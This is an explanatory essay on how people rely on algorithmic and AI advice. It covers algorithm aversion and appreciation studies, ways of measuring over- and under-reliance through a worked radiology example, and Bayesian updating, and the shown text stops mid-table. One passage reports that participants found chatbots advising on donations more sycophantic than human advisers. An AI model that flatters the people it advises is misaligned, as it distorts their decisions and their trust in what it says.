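If people reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong, letting them correct it might win them back. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea in their 2016 paper. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test and learned beforehand that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose between the model and their own predictions, under different rules about changing what the model had predicted:

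| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's predictions | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people in a university laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

(The laboratory experiment also had a group who received the model's predictions and could use them however they liked, so they had no choice to make.)

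People chose the model about as often when they could change each prediction by up to two percentiles as when they could change it by up to ten. Those limited to two changed predictions by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People seem to have wanted at least a little control over the result.

People often make a formula's predictions worse when they adjust them, but if they can change each prediction by at most two percentiles, they can add at most two percentiles to the average error. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used it.

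Participants in these two experiments chose before receiving any results, so the experiments could not show whether a little control over a model keeps people using it after they see it make mistakes. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten predictions, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied, rated it higher relative to themselves, and were more likely to choose a model for the next ten.

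This wish for control may have little to do with machines. In a further experiment, people also preferred using another participant's predictions when they could modify them. Perhaps people dislike committing themselves to any forecaster who will sometimes be wrong.

### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people were more willing to listen to a model than to other people. The study measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. Everyone doing a given task saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

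| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give more weight to the same advice when they believe a model produced it. When 119 researchers who study judgement and decision-making tried to predict the result of the dating experiment, on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

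People may give more weight to advice labeled "an algorithm" than to a stranger's guess because the label suggests a calculation over a lot of data, which they could sensibly expect to be more accurate. This objection is fair for a later experiment, in which the human adviser was a single participant. It is weaker for the songs and the dates, where people in the human condition read that the advice combined the answers of 275 or 48 others.

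People who favour an algorithm's advice over a person's can still rely on the algorithm too little. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, a participant should move about halfway towards the estimate of one equally good stranger, a weight of 0.5, and nearly all the way towards an average of 314 estimates, a weight close to 1. Participants gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell short of the ideal weight by 0.26 for the stranger and 0.66 for the algorithm.

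### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what people knew when they chose explain much of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In the earlier experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly divided, and the preference for the human appeared after people saw the model's errors. Both sets of findings could therefore be true of the same person, before and after seeing those errors.

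People also choose a model less often when the alternative is their own estimate rather than another person's. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without showing them any results. Of those choosing between the model and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and their own estimate. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. The difference therefore seems to reflect people's high opinion of themselves more than a low opinion of the model.

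Whether people appear to prefer a model also depends on how researchers measure reliance. Participants who bet on a forecaster for ten cases must choose only one, whereas those who receive advice can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. A person who moves 40% of the way towards a model's estimate, but only 25% towards another person's, shows algorithm appreciation, yet may still refuse to let the model make the whole decision.

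The effect of the kind of task is harder to assess. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and others in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. However, a doctor is a much stronger alternative to a computer than a random stranger is, and it is unclear how much weight one doctor's opinion deserves. The dating experiment also shows that people can favour an algorithm even when the task is subjective.

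But the participants in that experiment were predicting someone else's feelings. *Algorithm Appreciation*, by Logg and colleagues, repeats a suggestion that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. This fits the dating result, but Logg and colleagues did not test it, and most of their participants were estimating facts rather than making decisions for anyone.

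Seeing a model at work can also improve people's opinion of it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positive about AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be. People can see when a prediction of a student's rank is off by 22 percentiles, but ethical advice has no official answer to check it against, so they judge it by whether it seems sensible.

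Some people's preferences are not very firm. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, found that when people chose between a person and an algorithm to make decisions, the relative costs and benefits to them mattered even more than relative accuracy. People also tended to stay with the default, so an organisation that makes a model the default may get many people to use it without persuading them that it is better.

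### Capability and personalisation

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, Lu and colleagues propose that people favour AI only if it seems more capable than a human at the task and they see no need to be treated as individuals.

The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted the results to a common measure, Cohen's d:

d = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation.

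The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. A positive d means people favoured AI, and a negative d means they favoured humans. If people rate advisers from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a d of −0.50 means AI scored 0.75 points lower than humans on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the ratings given to humans are above the average rating given to AI.

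When AI seemed more capable and personalisation unnecessary, d was 0.27, a fairly small preference for AI. In all other conditions it was −0.50, a larger preference for humans. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. These are the results after the researchers removed eight outliers:

| AI seems more capable? | Personalisation seems necessary? | d | Range expected for 80% of new studies |
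|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

In the second row, people preferred humans even though AI seemed more capable. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a system that is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances. This preference is reasonable if the doctor knows relevant facts about them that the system lacks. But if the doctor looks only at the same image, they give up accuracy for personal attention.

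The ranges in the last column are wide, so even when both conditions favour AI, a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans. MIT Sloan, for example, mentions stock market forecasts as a case where people readily turn to AI over human experts, but University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans who preferred human expertise for forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The meta-analysis also covers only articles from 2000 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about people who now consult a chatbot every day.

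Lu and colleagues found more appreciation in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis that found a similar pattern. People who only evaluated a piece of advice rated human and AI advice about equally, while those who had to accept or reject it generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

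This may help explain why Logg's participants were so open to algorithms. They had to act on the advice, but how well they guessed a stranger's weight or a song's chart position affected only their chance of winning a small prize, while a patient choosing a treatment has their own health at stake.

### Preferring advice and following it

Someone who dislikes AI may still follow its advice. According to a Ракурс news report, *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people, scientists find"), seeing the advice as useful outweighed people's dislike of its source.

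People can dislike a source of advice and still be influenced by it. A slight difference in liking is enough to make them prefer one adviser to another, but influence depends on how they use the advice they receive. An investor might choose a human adviser over an AI every time but, when given only the AI's forecast, adjust their own estimate towards it as much as they would towards a human's.

People can rate AI advisers above human ones without making different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (too eager to please). The chatbots offered more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations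 more often. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Donating depends partly on what a person values, so advice may have changed fewer minds than it would on a question of fact.

Surveys of trust need careful reading for the same reason. *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More Than Finfluencers And Media* (Faridi, 2026) describes a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or planned to buy some within a year. According to Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. An investor could trust AI more than all of these and still prefer a professional adviser.

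Trading records are better evidence of influence. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked investors' questions and an AI assistant's answers to the investors' later trades on an American platform that introduced the assistant in November 2024. Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds, which spread money over many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. The expected return that investors gave up by holding too few different assets fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Baldinger compared adopters with other investors over time, but people chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they were already thinking of changing their investments.

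Attitudes to AI still matter in some settings. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining Human Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was right only half the time. When the guidance was labelled as coming from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Attitudes to humans made no such difference when the guidance was labelled as coming from humans.

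### Difficulty, confidence and expertise

People are more willing to use a model when a task makes them doubt themselves. In one of their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how 206 participants earned money for predicting students' ranks. Some had to come within 20 percentiles of a student's true rank, while others had a stricter target or lost money as their average error grew. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were also more confident in their own predictions than the others were (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67), but both groups had about the same confidence in the model's predictions.

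People who choose themselves over a model because the target is easier are making a mistake if they forget that it is easier for the model too. Suppose loosening the target raises a person's chance of success from 10% to 40% and the model's from 15% to 50%. The person has good reason to feel more confident, but the model is still the better choice, and its lead has grown from 5 to 10 percentage points.

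People who find a task difficult do not always rely more on advice. When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a weight from a photograph, those who found the task harder relied on the advice no more than those who found it easier. The researchers did not vary the task's difficulty, so this is weaker evidence about difficulty than the experiment with different targets.

Most people choose a model only when they are clearly more confident in it than in the human. In the 2015 experiments, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. Asking people how confident they are in a model will therefore overstate how many of them will use it.

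Professionals can be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues asked 70 people working in US national security and 301 members of the public to estimate a weight and make three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and was more accurate than the professionals when both groups received advice with that label.

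The sample was small, and the professionals made only three forecasts. On one, they had good reason to be sceptical of the advice, which gave only a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. One government did so on December 29. Even so, the professionals were less accurate across the three forecasts combined.

### Blame and appearances

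The choice can also depend on the consequences for the chooser, not just on who seems more likely to be right. Suppose an investment manager is right 70% of the time, and a correct decision counts as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 1. Relying on personal judgement then has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the manager would be blamed twice as much for a loss after following a model, a wrong decision made with the model counts as a loss of 2. Following a model that is right 80% of the time then has an expected value of 0.8 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4, so the extra blame cancels out the model's ten-point advantage in accuracy.

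Blame can also push people towards a model. If the manager's employer counts a loss from overruling the model as 2 but a loss from following it as only 1, personal judgement is worth 0.7 − (0.3 × 2) = 0.1. Following the model is worth more if it is right over 55% of the time, so the manager could benefit personally from following a model that is much less accurate than their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. Clients would be worse off in both examples, even though the manager is responding sensibly to the incentives.

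Whether the prospect of blame leads people toward a model or away from it depends on how others judge the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people would forgive an admissions committee for an error more readily than an admissions algorithm, which would make an official reluctant to introduce the algorithm. They also cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who knows this has a reason to ask a colleague even when the model is more accurate.

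Even when no error occurs, an employee may worry that following a model looks like laziness or a lack of skill. *Barriers to AI Adoption: Image Concerns at Work* (2025) treats such concerns as an obstacle to using AI. If these concerns hold people back, they should follow the model more often when nobody can see them do it. An employer who records every use of a model to encourage adoption could then reduce it.

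## How can we tell whether someone relies too much or too little?

People who follow a model to avoid blame, or refuse one because they dislike it, may still rely on it about as much as they should. To tell whether they do, researchers have to compare what people did with what would have served them best, and they disagree about how to do this.

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 chest X-rays for a disease and answers yes or no for each. She then sees a model's answer and may change her own. The two agree on 60 X-rays, and 54 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, where the model is right in 28 cases and the radiologist in 12. The model alone would therefore get 82 right, and the radiologist alone 66. She switches to the model's answer in 20 of the 40 disagreements, and 14 of those switches are correct. She keeps the rest of her answers. She is right in 6 of the other 20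 disagreements, so her final score is 54 + 14 + 6 = 74.

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the model's. The radiologist's final answer matched in 80 of 100 cases, an agreement rate of 80%, but 60 of those matches would have occurred without the model. The switch rate excludes them by measuring how often a person adopts the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. The radiologist did so in 20 of 40 cases, so her switch rate is 50%.

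Neither rate depends on whether the model was right. If she had switched to the correct answer all 20 times, she would have scored 86. If she had switched in all 12 cases where the model was wrong and in only 8 where it was right, she would have scored 62. Either way, her agreement rate would have been 80% and her switch rate 50%.

Final accuracy takes account of who was right, but we can't tell from it what went wrong. The radiologist scored 74 with the model's help, compared with 66 unaided and 82 for the model alone. She may have followed the model too rarely, in the wrong cases, or both. A colleague who scored 74 unaided and ignored the model would have the same final accuracy.

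All three measures are common even in experiments on appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such experiments and found that 16 reported accuracy, 8 reported the agreement rate and 8 reported the switch rate.

### Eight ways a case can turn out

For a fuller record, we can note whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of how to label these combinations. The last column shows how many of the radiologist's cases fall into each row.

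| First answer | Model | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 14 |
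| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 54 |

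Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view, which doesn't consider the person's first answer, given before they see the prediction. On this view, a person over-relies whenever they accept a wrong prediction and under-relies whenever they reject a correct one. The radiologist therefore over-relied 12 times. In six of those cases, however, her first answer was already wrong, so the model did not mislead her.

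Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to distinguish cases in which a model's advice led someone to abandon a correct answer from cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway. They argue that this difference matters ethically. Their view counts only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement. If the final answer differs from both the first answer and the advice, the authors doubt that "reliance" is the right word. Ten of the 22 studies use the appropriateness view.

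The other two use the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to describe how much a technology influences the people who use it, for better or worse. It labels all eight rows, but its terms are unusual. "Over-reliance" here means any switch to the model's answer, so a person who replaces a wrong answer with the model's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance".

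### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four rows they count in two fractions:

relative AI reliance = switches to a correct prediction / cases where the person was first wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the model wrong.

Both fractions run from 0 to 1. The radiologist switched to the model's answer in 14 of the 28 disagreements where the model was right, and kept her own answer in 6 of the 12 where it was wrong, so both her fractions are 0.5.

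Her final score equals the model's score, plus the number of model errors she corrected, minus the number of correct predictions she rejected: 82 + 6 − 14 = 74. Although her two fractions are equal, she introduces more errors than she corrects because the model is right in most of the disagreements.

Each fraction is hard to interpret without the other. Someone who always follows the model has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed out features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance could have concluded that the examples helped, while one who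 reported only relative self-reliance could have concluded that they did harm.

The sum of the two fractions shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. A person follows correct advice at a rate equal to their relative AI reliance, and wrong advice at a rate of 1 minus their relative self-reliance. If the fractions add up to 1, as the radiologist's do, the two rates are the same, and the person might as well have switched at random.

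In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's answer. For the 100 people who saw the answer without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. This means they followed correct advice about 30% of the time and wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they mostly kept their own answers whether the model was right or wrong. The small difference undercuts the researchers' interpretation of the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

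### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

In all three views, the quality of a decision depends on how it turned out. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that people have to decide before they know whether their own answer or the model's is correct. They can only judge which is more likely to be correct, and a sensible judgement will sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

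Suppose pacemakers make the model less accurate, and the radiologist can see one in 10 of the 40 X-rays she and the model disagree about. The model is right on only 2 of those 10, but on 26 of the other 30. Her best policy is to follow the model when there is no pacemaker and keep her own answer when there is one. She would then score 54 + 26 + 8 = 88, more than she or the model could score alone.

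Even this policy looks flawed in hindsight. It accepts four wrong predictions, which are faults under both the traditional and appropriateness views, and it rejects two correct ones. Its relative AI reliance is 26/28, or 0.93, and its relative self-reliance is 8/12, or 0.67. If nothing else on the X-rays shows when the model is wrong, a person could have avoided those six mistakes only by luck.

Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They note that people can't detect errors that follow no pattern, and they expect a score of 1 on both fractions to remain a theoretical goal. They add that if all of a model's errors followed no pattern, people should always follow the model when it is more accurate than they are and never when it is less accurate. The disagreement is therefore about whether a measure should count unavoidable mistakes as faults in the person's reliance.

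Guo and colleagues also point out that judging reliance in hindsight can lead to contradictory conclusions. A person who does better with a model than alone, but worse than the model, would seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong predictions, and conclude that such people rely on the model too much. The radiologist, for example, accepts 12 of the 18 wrong predictions (67%) but rejects only 14 of the 82 correct ones (17%), which looks like serious over-reliance under the traditional view. But she would have gained eight points by accepting every prediction.

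The hotel experiment has the opposite problem. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the relative AI reliance of 0.30 as severe under-reliance. The model was 86% accurate in general, but they had picked eight reviews that it got right and eight that it got wrong, so it was only 50% accurate in the experiment. Participants were right 55.5% of the time before they saw its answers. Anyone who couldn't tell its good advice from its bad would have done best to ignore it. But participants didn't know how the reviews had been picked, so they might reasonably have followed the model more often than they did.

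Counting mistakes also weights them all equally. If the person has a 49% chance of being right and the model has a 51% chance, following the person instead of the model lowers the chance of a correct decision by only 2 percentage points. If the chances are 5% and 95%, the same choice lowers it by 90 points.

### Separating the two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues define reliance as a probability. A person's reliance level is the chance that they choose the model's answer, given that it differs from their own:

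reliance level = P(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's own answer).

Some researchers compare how often a person follows the model with how often an imaginary rational decision-maker would. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, knows how often the person and the model are each right in cases of that kind, and picks the answer with the higher expected score. Someone who follows the model more often than this decision-maker over-relies, and someone who follows it less often under-relies. The researchers measure how much this matters by how much score the person loses.

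| Quantity | Meaning | Radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person follows the model | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Appropriate reliance level | The same share for the rational decision-maker | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Rational baseline | Expected score from always using the model or always using the person, whichever is better | 82 |
| Rational benchmark | Best expected score from choosing case by case | 88 |
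| Best score at the person's reliance level | Expected score from following the model just as often, but in the best cases | 80.7 |
| Actual score | What the person achieved | 74 |

To find the fifth figure, suppose the radiologist still follows the model in only 20 disagreements, all of them cases without a pacemaker. She can expect to be right in 20 × 26/30, or about 17.3, of those cases. She keeps her own answer in the other 10 disagreements without a pacemaker, where she can expect to be right about 1.3 times, and in the 10 with a pacemaker, where she is right 8 times. Adding the 54 cases in which she and the model were both right gives a total of about 80.7.

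The gap between the benchmark of 88 and the radiologist's actual 74 has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. She follows it too seldom, which accounts for 88 − 80.7 = 7.3 points. Discrimination loss comes from following the model in the wrong cases, and it accounts for the remaining 80.7 − 74 = 6.7 points, nearly half the gap.

To make experiments comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that choosing case by case could add to the better of the two alone:

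reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline).

In the example, the divisor is 88 − 82 = 6, so the losses become about 1.2 and 1.1. They total 2.3, so the radiologist lost more than twice what she could have added to the model.

The two losses are not independent, so reliance loss is a poor guide to what a person would gain just by following the model more often. If the radiologist followed it in 30 disagreements instead of 20, but still chose them no better than chance, she would score 78 on average, a gain of 4 points rather than 7.3. A reliance level of 75% is best only for someone who uses the pacemakers. If she can't, she should follow the model in all 40 disagreements, which would give her a score of 82. Guo and colleagues acknowledge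 that in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The division can still change what researchers conclude from an experiment. In one by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the model too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the model less would therefore have done little good, because they needed help to see which of its answers were doubtful.

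Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) ran another experiment with fake hotel reviews. A reanalysis found the benchmark only slightly above the baseline, because the model was so much better than the participants that even a perfect chooser would have gained little from their answers. The experiment could show whether people followed the model, but it was poorly suited to showing whether people and the model could do better together than either alone.

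The main difficulty with this approach is estimating the benchmark. Pacemakers are easy to count, but every hotel review is different, so nobody can look up how often the model was right about identical reviews. If researchers treat each review as unique, the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows the answer, and the benchmark again depends on hindsight. If they group similar reviews, they may overlook differences that a careful reader could have used. Guo and colleagues treat the first estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. They used the upper bound for their main results and checked that their conclusions also held with the lower one.

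The benchmark also assumes that the decision-maker knows how often the model is right in each kind of case. A radiologist in her first week with a model can't know that it is often wrong about patients with pacemakers. Her discrimination loss may come from missing information or from carelessness, and its size doesn't show which. The framework further assumes that people choose either their own answer or the model's, so it does not cover people who move their answer only partway towards the prediction.

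### Higher accuracy without better judgement

If a model is usually right, almost anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work this out for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the prediction straight away and give no first answer. Let q be the model's accuracy and a the share of all its predictions that people follow. If people can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones, their expected accuracy is

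a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q).

In a choice between two options, people are right when they follow a correct prediction or reject a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow half its predictions at random, they will be right 50% of the time on average. If a new screen design or a memo gets them to follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 66%, even though they are no better at spotting errors.

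Equal gains in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, of which seven are right, and people who follow five of them at random score 50% on average. After one change to the system, they follow only three predictions, all correct. They reject all three of the model's errors but also four correct predictions, and score 60%. After a different change, they follow nine predictions, including all three errors, and reject one correct prediction, again scoring 60%. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the model's errors should prefer the first change, but it could not tell from accuracy alone which change it had made.

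*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to a model's advice raised the measured rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

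Doing better than the model is a harder test, but people can pass it by luck. If a model is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows seven of its predictions at random, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the person has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the model. Larger samples don't always remove the problem. If the model is right in 60 cases out of 100 and the person follows 95 predictions at random, the chance is 31.4%, because only three of the five rejections need to be correct.

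Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance differently, which can mislead anyone comparing studies. They say that people over-rely when the share of predictions they follow exceeds the model's accuracy, since they must then be accepting at least one error. The radiologist's model is 82% accurate. Her best available policy follows it in 90 cases out of 100, including the 60 in which she and the model agree, so that policy is over-reliance by their definition.

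Their results do show that people who follow a good model too rarely can't make up for it with skill. If a model is 90% accurate, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its predictions can't do better than the model, however well they choose which ones to follow. They would be rejecting more than 20 predictions in every 100, and at most 10 of those could be wrong.

### What laboratory measures leave open

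Even a perfect measure of reliance describes only the people and the task in the experiment. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online. About a third of the studies used a simulated model. Someone paid a few cents per correct answer to judge hotel reviews has little knowledge to help them catch a model's mistakes and little reason to try. Radiologists have more knowledge of their task and more reason to catch mistakes, so results from novices may not apply to them.

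*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied a great deal. One measure, self-anchoring, compares the odds that clinicians wrongly kept their first answer with the odds that they rightly switched to the AI's. For MRI scans it was 6.94, and any value above 1 means that clinicians rejected good advice more often than they followed it. Averaging across such different settings, or applying one setting's figure to another, could hide the problem a hospital needs to find.

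Language models are harder to study with these measures, which need a clear moment of decision and an answer that is right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation may have neither. If a chatbot argues for each of two options, and a user accepts its argument for one but then chooses the other, it is unclear whether the user relied on the chatbot.

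Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether the user achieved the outcome they wanted, checking days or weeks later if necessary. They define over-reliance as relying on a language model and not getting that outcome. This works where no answer key exists, but it has the same weakness as the eight-row table. A patient who follows sound advice but is unlucky would count as having over-relied. They also recommend recording whether users check sources, which gives some evidence of how people decided and does not depend on luck.

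Most of the measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, as participants in 20 of the 22 studies did. Many real decisions don't include this step, and adding it may change how people use the prediction. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that their participants became attached to their first answers, which could explain why they rarely switched.

Two comparisons suggest that it matters whether people answer before or after seeing the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They found that people who answered before seeing the model's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on classifying everyday images and found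 that people who answered first followed the model less and were less accurate. Results from a study that asks for a first answer may therefore not apply to a clinic where the prediction is already on the screen.

Instead of asking people for an answer before they see the model's prediction, researchers can estimate what that answer would have been. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting it from the answers of people who handled the same cases without advice. This method can show how often people in a group follow the model when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. However, it can't establish whether a particular radiologist would have caught the disease in a particular X-ray if the model had not cleared it.

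## How do people combine a prediction with what they already know?

A radiologist who thinks a disease is 70% likely and then sees a model's prediction has to combine the two into one estimate. Probability theory has a rule for doing this, called Bayesian updating. Researchers use it as a benchmark for people's answers.

### The benchmark

The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% means odds of 70/30, or 2.33. New evidence multiplies the odds:

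new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing this evidence if the disease is present / chance of seeing it if the disease is absent.

Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A flag is four times as common among the sick, so its likelihood ratio is 4. It raises the radiologist's odds that the patient is sick from 2.33 to 9.33, or from a probability of 70% to 90%. If the model doesn't flag the patient, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and the probability falls to 37%.

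Two independent pieces of evidence can together make a conclusion likely even when either alone would leave it unlikely. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

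A prediction can mislead someone who follows this rule, but on average it can't make their decisions worse. Suppose the radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of being sick, 70 of them are sick, and she treats anyone whose chance is above 50%. Without the model, she treats all 100 and is right about 70. With the model, she stops treating the 38 patients it predicts are healthy. Fourteen of them are sick and are harmed by the prediction, but the other 24 are healthy, so she is now right about 80 patients. She can always ignore the model, so she changes a decision only when the change lowers her expected loss. This holds only if she knows how often the model is wrong and how its errors relate to what she has already seen.

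### Weighing the evidence wrongly

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from the benchmark with a formula adapted from work by the economist David Grether. It uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition:

reported log-odds = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log-odds from the person's own information).

Here b is the weight a person gives the AI's prediction, and d is the weight they give their own information. A correct Bayesian has b = d = 1. A person who gives the AI too much weight relative to their own information (b > d) shows automation bias, and one who gives it too little (b < d) shows automation neglect.

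People can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. A radiologist and a model that examine the same X-ray may both be reacting to the same shadow, so the model's flag tells her less than it would tell someone who hadn't seen the image. Treating such overlapping evidence as independent is signal dependence neglect. Here is how each mistake affects the radiologist who starts at 70%:

| Situation | Odds | Probability |
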